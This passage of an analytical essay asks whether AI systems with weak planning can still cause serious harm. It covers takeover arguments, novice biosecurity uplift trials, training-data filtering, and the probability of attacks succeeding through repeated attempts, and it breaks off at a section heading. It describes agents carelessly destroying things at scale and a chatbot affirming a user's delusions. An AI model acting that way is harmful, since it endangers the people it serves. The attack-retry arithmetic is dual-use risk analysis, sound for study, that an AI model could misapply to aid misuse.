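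Voting reduces small error rates very quickly when the errors are independent. A model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If the system instead waits until one answer has five votes, it makes a wrong move only when five errors arrive before five correct answers, which happens about once in 80 million moves. The chance of getting through the whole puzzle is then about 99%. More votes don't help if the model tends to make the same mistake on a particular move. In the experiment, a few moves did need many more rounds of voting than the rest, but none caused an error.

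The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case, though, because a simple rule gives the right next move at every point. The system had to follow a plan accurately for a very long time but didn't have to invent one. Most real work doesn't divide into a million small questions that can each be put to a vote, and a system can't take back a move that has already alerted an opponent. The experiment is good evidence that a system can complete many more steps than its model could alone. It is much weaker evidence that a system can find plans in unfamiliar situations when its model can't, which is closer to what Baum and Carlsmith think a takeover would need.

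A person can also supply the missing plan, as Kambhampati acknowledged in his thread. Someone who already knows their goal and the rough order of steps may need a model only for the individual steps. Baum's estimate and Carlsmith's conditions don't apply in that case, because the goal is the person's.

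## The case that AI can do serious harm without planning well

Some early warnings about language models came from people who did not think the models were very intelligent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technology, published *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) within weeks of GPT-4's release. He considered language models an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at nearly everything. His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has access to the world through other software. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

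Marcus argued that harm depends less on intelligence than on power, and that power often depends on access. In principle, "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". The idiot wouldn't need to plan, because other people have already built the missiles, chosen the targets and arranged for everything to follow from one order. Many ordinary systems, such as payments networks and hospital prescribing software, work the same way on a smaller scale. A short command sets off a long chain of consequences, which the person or system issuing it doesn't need to understand.

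So a person can consistently doubt the models and fear them. The AI systems in Baum's and Carlsmith's takeover arguments have to seize power, but Marcus is talking about power that people hand over. Marcus told Big Think, an online publisher, that an AI that turns everybody into paperclips is not "a realistic terror". According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he told a conference that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, and also that "you can't really align them". Aligning a model means making it reliably do what people intend.

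Marcus doesn't separate the danger of relying on AI from the danger of criminals misusing it, though, and unreliability affects the two in opposite ways. The more mistakes a model makes, the more danger it poses to a hospital that depends on it, but the same mistakes usually make a criminal less dangerous. Marcus's examples of misuse come largely from a Europol report on fraud, impersonation and terrorism, and some tolerate mistakes better than others. The sender of a clumsy phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into giving up a password, loses almost nothing if it fails, while someone making an explosive can lose a hand through one wrong step. Marcus also suggested that terrorism and mass propaganda, both boosted by language models, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. That would take a long chain of events, and Marcus admitted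 to having "no earthly idea" how likely it was.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language it has seen, with no reference to meaning. They thought this made the models more dangerous, because readers automatically look for a person's intention behind fluent words, and no one is accountable for what a model writes. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with generated posts, so that a newcomer felt surrounded by like-minded people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Someone seeking forbidden information could use a model's answers as clues for a better web search, without trusting any of them. In each case, the harm comes from people using or acting on the software's output, and the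 software plans nothing.

### When a person supplies the plan

Carlsmith's three conditions describe a single AI system, but people already plan, and many of them understand power very well. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is very good at breaking into networks and writing persuasive messages but has no goals or sense of strategy. Officers choose which government to target and decide when to strike, when to stay hidden and how to respond once the other side notices something. The system carries out their decisions. The agency and the system together meet Carlsmith's conditions, although the system alone does not.

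Stuxnet is the natural precedent. The United States built this malicious software, by most accounts together with Israel, to sabotage the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. It changed the centrifuges' speed while their operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet had no goals of its own. Its makers spent years collecting intelligence about the plant and working out what the code should do once inside.

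Stuxnet shows that a tool that does no planning itself can carry out a very sophisticated attack. It doesn't show that AI would put such attacks within many people's reach, because planning and intelligence work accounted for much of Stuxnet's cost, and in this scenario people still have to do both. AI would make a big difference only if it lowered the cost of something would-be attackers lack.

A defender of Carlsmith could reply that if the human and the machine together meet all three conditions, then the conditions were right, and planning is still necessary for catastrophe. That seems logically correct, but it gives little comfort to anyone who hoped that weak planning *in the model* would keep people safe. Having a human involved also changes how the harm can be prevented. Police, spies and courts have long experience of stopping people who plot together, since plotters talk to each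 other, spend money and sometimes inform on each other. That experience doesn't help much with a machine whose goals nobody can read. But a plotter who has a capable model needs fewer accomplices, so there are fewer people who might inform.

An AI tool that needs a human to plan is likely to arrive before one that can plan for itself, because it requires less advanced technology. Someone could therefore think that autonomous AI is the greater danger in the long run and still want to deal with human-directed AI sooner.

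A second objection is that this is just the old problem of dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, as chemistry, aircraft and the internet do. The usual answer is that AI is different because one system covers so many fields, copying software costs almost nothing, and the systems keep improving. History seems to support the point about copying most strongly. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while copying a file requires no such material. An old problem can still be serious, and people have handled some dual-use technologies well and others badly.

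The objection about human attention is more interesting, because it gives a limit on planning some real work to do. A person can direct only so many systems at once. If each one can work alone for a time $T$ before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the person a time $a$, then one person can keep about

$$N = \frac{T}{a}$$

of them busy. With a one-minute decision every ten minutes, that is ten systems. If they can work alone for two hours, it is 120. How long a system can go without help depends on its planning competence, so a competence ceiling would keep each criminal's operation fairly small, while an autonomous AI that directed its own copies would have no such limit. The formula stops mattering, however, for any harm that needs no supervision once it has started. Nobody has to watch over a computer virus, or a million emails.

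### Three ways to do harm without a long plan

Harm that doesn't depend on a machine's planning can come about by at least three routes, and each needs something different from the model.

**Supplying knowledge.** A person trying to do something dangerous may get stuck on one step and ask a model for help. The model only has to answer a question, which may take a single reply. Kambhampati's doubts about GPT-4 don't apply here, because they were about its plans, not its knowledge. If anything, approximate retrieval is well suited to finding the relevant passage in millions of technical documents and putting it into plain words.

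The risk on this route depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet alone. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found. Uplift may also be low for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognizing when a cell culture is going wrong. And a model that is sometimes wrong is a worse adviser to beginners than to experts, because beginners can't spot its mistakes.

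An AI agent with real permissions can do serious harm by acting carelessly at scale, even if nobody intends it. Suppose an agent destroys something important once in every 100,000 tasks. An office that gives it 50 tasks a day would wait about five and a half years, on average, for its first disaster, and would reasonably regard the agent as safe. If customers around the world give it ten million tasks a day, it would cause about a hundred disasters daily. Testing wouldn't easily catch the problem, since a thousand trial runs have only about a 1% chance of showing the failure.

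A more competent agent should make fewer mistakes per task, but its owners will also give it more tasks, more access and less supervision. Better planning could therefore increase or reduce total harm, depending on which effect is larger.

**Producing harmful output.** Sometimes a model's words or pictures are harmful by themselves. A chatbot that agrees with everything a delusional person tells it can make the delusion worse. A fake sexual image humiliates its subject as soon as other people see it. The model needs only fluency and an audience, not tools, permissions or a second step. Bender and Gebru's point about readers applies most directly here, because the text harms the person who takes it seriously. A limit on planning would hardly reduce these harms. Some of them, such as the slow spread of a stereotype through millions of generated pages, don't come from any single act that someone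 could have stopped.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

Someone can accept all three routes without thinking that AI is exceptionally dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, treat such harms as real but familiar in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and through institutions that had time to respond.

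Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marcus that power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Unlike Baum, they don't rest their hopes on a limit to AI's competence. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers who adopted their view after GPT-5's disappointing release that they may have misunderstood that view. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, so people have many chances to intervene between its development and any harm.

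One argument that accidents can be limited is that the people who deploy AI systems have reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Engineers also know many ways to limit what a faulty system can do. They can restrict its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that halt it when a measurement crosses a threshold.

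Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to users, so companies had little reason to fix the algorithms. Harm from careless agents looks more like a car crash, at least when there is a log of what the agent did, while harm from a model's output looks more like the social media case. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in the later guide, noting that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, although the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised by then.

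Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual defence against misuse is in the wrong place. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but whether a request is dangerous often depends on context the model doesn't have. An attacker who wants to get into a company might look through employees' social media profiles, pick out a target, have a friendly email written and then use the stolen password. Marketing departments do most of the same things. Only the attacker's own program joins the steps together, so a model given one step can't tell that it is part of an attack. They would therefore put the main defences further downstream, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. One of the essays listed in their *At a glance* compares an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

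This argument also starts from the idea that the plan comes from a person, but it concludes that the model therefore isn't the best place to stop it. That is convincing for phishing, where each step is innocent by itself, but less so for a request that is suspicious by itself, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that refusals make misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

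The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of safety, partly because AI has dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concedes that although slow adoption protects jobs, because companies take years to reorganise, an attacker can start using a new tool without anyone's approval. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Security researchers have had "superhuman" bug-finding programs for years, and since anybody could use them, software makers used them to fix their own products. The essay also acknowledges that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now.

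Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For biological weapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who has dangerous materials. They prefer it to restricting the models, because rivals catch up within months and one breach makes a restriction useless everywhere. Analysts at RAND (2026), a research organisation, likewise argue that managing AI's accidents and misuse well may become increasingly critical to a country's success. But Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and in November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called it the most neglected defence. They have shown that societies could contain most of these harms, but whether societies will do so depends on politics, and their own evidence on that is discouraging.

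### Where the views part

Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all think a system can do harm without being brilliant, and none of them expects a machine to take over the world soon. Marcus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, and all three disagree with people who find weak planning reassuring, over a few questions of fact.

The danger depends first on what attackers lack. If they have materials and a plan but are missing some information, a model that plans badly could still make them much more dangerous. If they lack a workable plan, weak planning is a safeguard. If the obstacle is laboratory equipment, hands-on skill or the wish to kill people, models that are better at supplying information or at planning will change less than one might fear. Kapoor and Narayanan think that materials, equipment and tacit know-how are the main obstacles to biological attacks. The main obstacles may be different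 for hacking, where almost everything an attacker uses is software.

People also disagree about whether many attempts can make up for low reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard reported that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, a distinction that matters for misuse. Suppose two models each succeed 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of tasks and the other fails at random. An attacker who can retry will get nearly everything out of the second model, but will never succeed at the tasks the first one always fails. A hospital would be better off with the first model, because staff can learn where it fails and keep it away from those cases. So we can learn little about danger from a single accuracy score until we know who is using the model and how a failed attempt affects them.

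Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, for example, would break a traffic law and be sent back for repairs the same day. Minor jobs would expose common failures, but an agent could complete all of them without revealing a one-in-100,000 failure. Societies can cope with a hundred unrelated accidents a day in a hundred different offices. A shared cause would be worse, such as a faulty update that reaches every copy of an agent at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though they blame the concentration of power in one company more than the AI.

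The hardest question to settle is whether any of this harm would be catastrophic. Marcus thought that many people could die, though perhaps not everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor think the broader social harms of AI are unlikely to be existential, and they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its makers never intended, by far the most speculative risk they consider. Another possibility is that a small group of people uses capable AI tools to take power and keep it. Humanity would survive, but nearly everyone would lose any say in the future, and the group could do the planning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because much of it is classified and the subject would need its own study. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it excludes the setting closest to Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes, where an unreliable system could have the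 most power.

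## Is missing knowledge what holds attackers back?

The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have given people the same tasks with and without a model and counted how many succeeded. Biology is also where the worry about retrieved knowledge is strongest, since a model trained on the virology literature might supply what a would-be attacker lacks.

Most of these studies try to measure uplift. If a share $p_M$ of the people with a model and a share $p_I$ of those with only the internet complete the task, then

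$$\text{uplift} = \frac{p_M}{p_I}$$

An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio leaves out how likely success was in the first place. If a model raised someone's chance from one in a million to three in a million, the uplift would be 3, but the danger would still be tiny.

The main alternative to the missing-knowledge explanation is that attackers lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. If so, models should help a lot with written work and much less with laboratory work.

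### Written work

Within an hour, participants in a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT got chatbots to identify pathogens that might cause a pandemic and suggest ways to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether participants would have done as well with a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises two controlled studies from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat, and those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. RAND asked people playing attackers to write plans, and found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model.

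Those results describe models of the GPT-4 generation and are now mostly of historical interest. Models from mid-2025 had a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 novices, run for Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten of the novices had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computing task under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

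The odds of a right answer, $p/(1-p)$ for accuracy $p$, were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, at a little over 17% compared with about 5%. This is a big effect, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI models, while virologists scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the comparison probably favors the novices, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap that way.

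Models often did even better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that many saw the right answer and rejected it. The main exception was a broad set of very hard academic questions, where people and models did better together than either did alone.

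One of the eight tasks, a long exercise in virology design, showed no uplift, and it may be the most informative. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that explained the central technique. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Their explanation is that the models' advantage had been in searching, and participants who were given the paper needed to read rather than search. Because of a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models, the result is only suggestive. But it is what one would expect if models help mainly by retrieving the right passage.

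In a newer trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, a small group of novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some used a model called Beam and others used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. However, participants relied only on their assigned model, so the trial compares the two models but can't show how much either helps beyond what novices could do with the internet. The developers also cite the small sample and one extreme result as limitations.

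### At the laboratory bench

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran an early test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with the model finished, against one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot showed that such a study was feasible, but it is too small to settle much. The researchers also noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound kept telling volunteers to press the red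 button on machines that had no red button.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then did the experiment at a much larger scale for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

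Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everything in the laboratory was low-risk, and the virus was harmless. Staff told the participants what they had to achieve, but they had to find their own procedures and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could retry as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

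The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The completion rate for each task comes from Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
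| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares four people with five, so one different result could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. They calculate that, at the lower completion rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect on completion, but little else.

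Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift is a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves a little less trust than the measure they had registered in advance.

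The benefit is clearer in partial progress. Across the 22 steps that made up the tasks, more people in the model group completed each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. So models seem to have helped novices start and get further, though most still didn't finish.

### Why the help ran out

A lack of tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, and some of the evidence fits it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. By the end, people in the model group had a lower opinion of the models than in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that they were missing out.

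But experts usually describe growing cells as a task that depends on tacit skill, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it. It is also the task where models helped most. The model group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which required picking the correct fragments and chemicals, and the models often got these wrong. People with models requested their materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This looks more like a problem of bad advice that beginners couldn't recognise than of poor manual skill.

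If the bottleneck is manual skill and observation, better models will change little until people can delegate the physical work. That may not be far off, since Chan and colleagues describe a language model writing instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. If the bottleneck is wrong advice, better models should help novices fairly directly, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems already make far fewer errors with DNA sequences.

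The trial also comes close to showing what happens when a model knows a great deal but plans only moderately well. Its models included o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. GPT-5, the best planner among them, became available only on the 28th day, and METR put its 50% time horizon at a little over two hours. Novices therefore had help from models with expert-level book knowledge but, by today's standards, poor planning ability, and the uplift was modest. This supports people who find weak planning reassuring, because the participants largely had to order the steps, notice failures and work out the causes themselves, and most couldn't do it in eight weeks even with the facts at hand.

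It is uncertain how well the result applies to a real attacker, whose task would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and let people do the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask people for help under a false pretext and put more effort into learning to use the models. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a model can analyze a picture of a cell culture. Still, participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, which counts against the idea that they simply weren't trying hard enough.

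### What trained biologists gain

People with more training should be able to do more with the same adviser, because they know what to ask and notice wrong answers. Anthropic tested this on written plans in a trial described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

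The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these fatal mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 among ten who used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Their procedures were significantly better than those of a control group of six with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and all but two had at least four fatal mistakes. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Results from groups this small are noisy. In an earlier trial, biologists using the even older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they had an extra day.

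Mythos Preview also wrote five procedures as an agent, without a biologist, and averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. So the model can now supply both the facts and the plan, at least on paper. People still have to judge which parts of the plan won't work, and the people in this trial mostly couldn't do that either.

Other experts who tested the model described the same weakness. They said it covered in one session what would have taken them weeks of reading, but it tended to suggest complicated designs over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on users' bad ideas without pointing out the problems. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one of them warned that this might be an illusion, since people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

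Later exercises used a defensive task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each two-person team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using models. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise later that year with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better overall, though the best generalist team outscored one of them on every measure.

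Six teams in one round and five in the other are too few to show which group is better. Both rounds suggest that a trained biologist with a model can now close much of the gap with a specialist in a neighbouring field, at least in writing. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting small technical problems. Anthropic also reports that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

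In the Mythos 5 tests, five teams of three non-experts tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the material. All of their plans had critical gaps.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Outside reviewers agreed in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. However, they criticised how heavily the conclusion relied on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and the fact that no outside organisation had checked the biological and chemical claims. For known weapons, Anthropic already assumes that its strongest models could significantly help people with basic technical training, so it restricts those models.

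### Novices or trained people?

The two laboratory trials tested novices, and researchers disagree about whether that is the right group to worry about. The case for it is about numbers. The expected number of successful attackers in a group is

$$N \times w \times p$$

where $N$ is the size of the group, $w$ the share who want to cause mass death and $p$ the chance that one of them succeeds. The United States has more than 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology, a ratio of about 1,500 to one. If the wish to kill is equally common in both groups, novices are the greater danger unless a trained biologist is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

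That margin is less safe than it may sound, because it depends on a novice having some real chance of completing the whole project. Participants in the Active Site trial had a free laboratory and harmless materials, yet only about one in 17 finished three separate exercises. If a novice's chance of making and using a weapon is practically zero, multiplying it by 300 million or by an uplift of 1.4 still gives very little.

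The trained group has mattered more in past attacks than its size suggests. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher in the US Army's biodefence programme had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone with that training needs no help from a model. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological weapons failed. A model might plausibly have helped a group like this, which had the will and the equipment but ran into specific technical problems.

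People with some training also matter because they should benefit from AI before novices do. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and evaluate the answers, while specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed. OpenAI's 2024 study weakly supports this. With GPT-4, trained biologists gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If this is right, a regulator who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will learn of the danger only after AI has been helping better-trained people for some time.

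Experts, however, are much harder to study than beginners because they vary more. Random assignment produces comparable groups of beginners, but experts can range from a postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience to a professor with twenty. One way around this is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and compare each person's two results. In a piece for METR, a co-author of the Active Site trial acknowledges that it covered only one kind of threat and calls for researchers to start piloting expert studies now. The co-author says the trial cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for over a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running.

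Researchers could sensibly use novice trials to measure how much skill the tools can replace, and trials with partly trained people as an early warning. We would not learn much from either about a state weapons programme, which has its own specialists and would probably gain little in relative terms. But a small gain there could matter more than a large gain for a lone amateur.

### How forecasters changed their minds

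The Active Site result surprised both forecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute) reports predictions that 77 people made before the result was known. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the model group did.

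Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without the models and 40% with them. They may have underestimated how much they know that a beginner doesn't, which would itself be a sign of tacit knowledge. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but still expected the models to double the success rate.

The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as human-caused. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

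That is a small response to a big surprise, but it seems reasonable, because most of these people had never thought the danger came mainly from novices with chatbots. Their answers to another question support this. When the institute asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all the risk came from novices held back by a lack of laboratory skill, a fivefold rise in success should have multiplied the estimate by about five. It slightly more than doubled, which implies, very roughly, that a third of the risk comes from such novices.

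The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Models have generally improved faster than such forecasts predicted, so these numbers deserve less confidence than the lowered estimate of outbreak risk. The next trial's results can still be compared with these forecasts.

### Taking the knowledge out

If models are dangerous because they reproduce text from their training data, developers could make them safer by removing the dangerous text before training. Removing it also tests the retrieval view, because a model that only retrieves should lose an ability when its source text is gone, while one that can work things out should recover some of it.

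In biology, models seem to rely heavily on what is already published. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of biology task done entirely on a computer. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, but the agents did better where published knowledge and well-documented procedures covered the problem than on a task that needed new reasoning. Anthropic's experts similarly found Mythos Preview excellent at summarising the literature but rarely original.

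In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several fairly small language models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. That resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because further training easily removes a refusal learned late in training.

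However, O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Filtering therefore protects against an attacker with an internet connection only to the extent that the relevant documents are hard to find, and agents with search tools are good at finding documents.

Filtering has also proved less durable in models that learn from DNA sequences. Evo 2 learned to predict DNA much as a language model learns to predict text, and its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later trained it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses and gave it a modest ability to make predictions about one of them. How limited this ability was may matter as much as the fact that the model gained it, but the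 further training took much less effort than building the original model.

Hacking is the hardest case for the retrieval view. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the removed material.

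Some attack material may have slipped through the filter, which would weaken this conclusion, but the more likely explanation is that hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming skill. A model that can write and repair code can often work out how the code will fail, and no developer will remove programming from the training data. Much of what virologists know, however, came from experiments, and a model that has never read the results can't easily deduce them. Filtering should therefore protect better against biological misuse than against hacking, where a capable model can rebuild much of what its developers removed.

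## Can many cheap attempts make up for unreliability?

A model with hacking skills will still fail often, and whether those failures protect anyone depends on what happens to the attacker after each one. A burglar who sets off an alarm has to run, whereas a program guessing the password to a stolen file can keep guessing.

### Steps and attempts

Suppose an attack takes $n$ steps, each step works with probability $p$ whatever happened before it, and one failure ruins the whole attack. The attack then succeeds with probability

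$$q = p^n$$

With 50 steps at 90% each, $q$ is about 0.5%, which looks hopeless. But the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

and for 1,000 attempts that is 99.4%. On average, the attacker would need 194.

In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research, an agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average but beat the existing method in only one of 15 full runs. That success rate is too low for most jobs, but it may be enough for someone who can measure every result and discard the failures.

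Repetition has limits because each extra step multiplies the average number of attempts needed. If the same attack took 100 steps, that average would rise from 194 to about 38,000. If it stayed at 50 steps but the model got each one right only 80% of the time, the average would be about 70,000. A thousand attempts can therefore make success likely for a fairly good planner but would help a bad one very little. If AI planning ability stayed low, it would still limit attacks in which every step must go right.

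In many attacks, the attacker can see which step failed. With the original numbers, an attacker who learns the outcome only at the end needs about 9,700 steps on average to succeed. One who notices each failure immediately but has to start again needs about 1,900, and one who can repeat the failed step needs about 56. Being able to see and retry each failed step therefore removes nearly all of the protection that a long chain seemed to offer.

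### Where repetition stops helping

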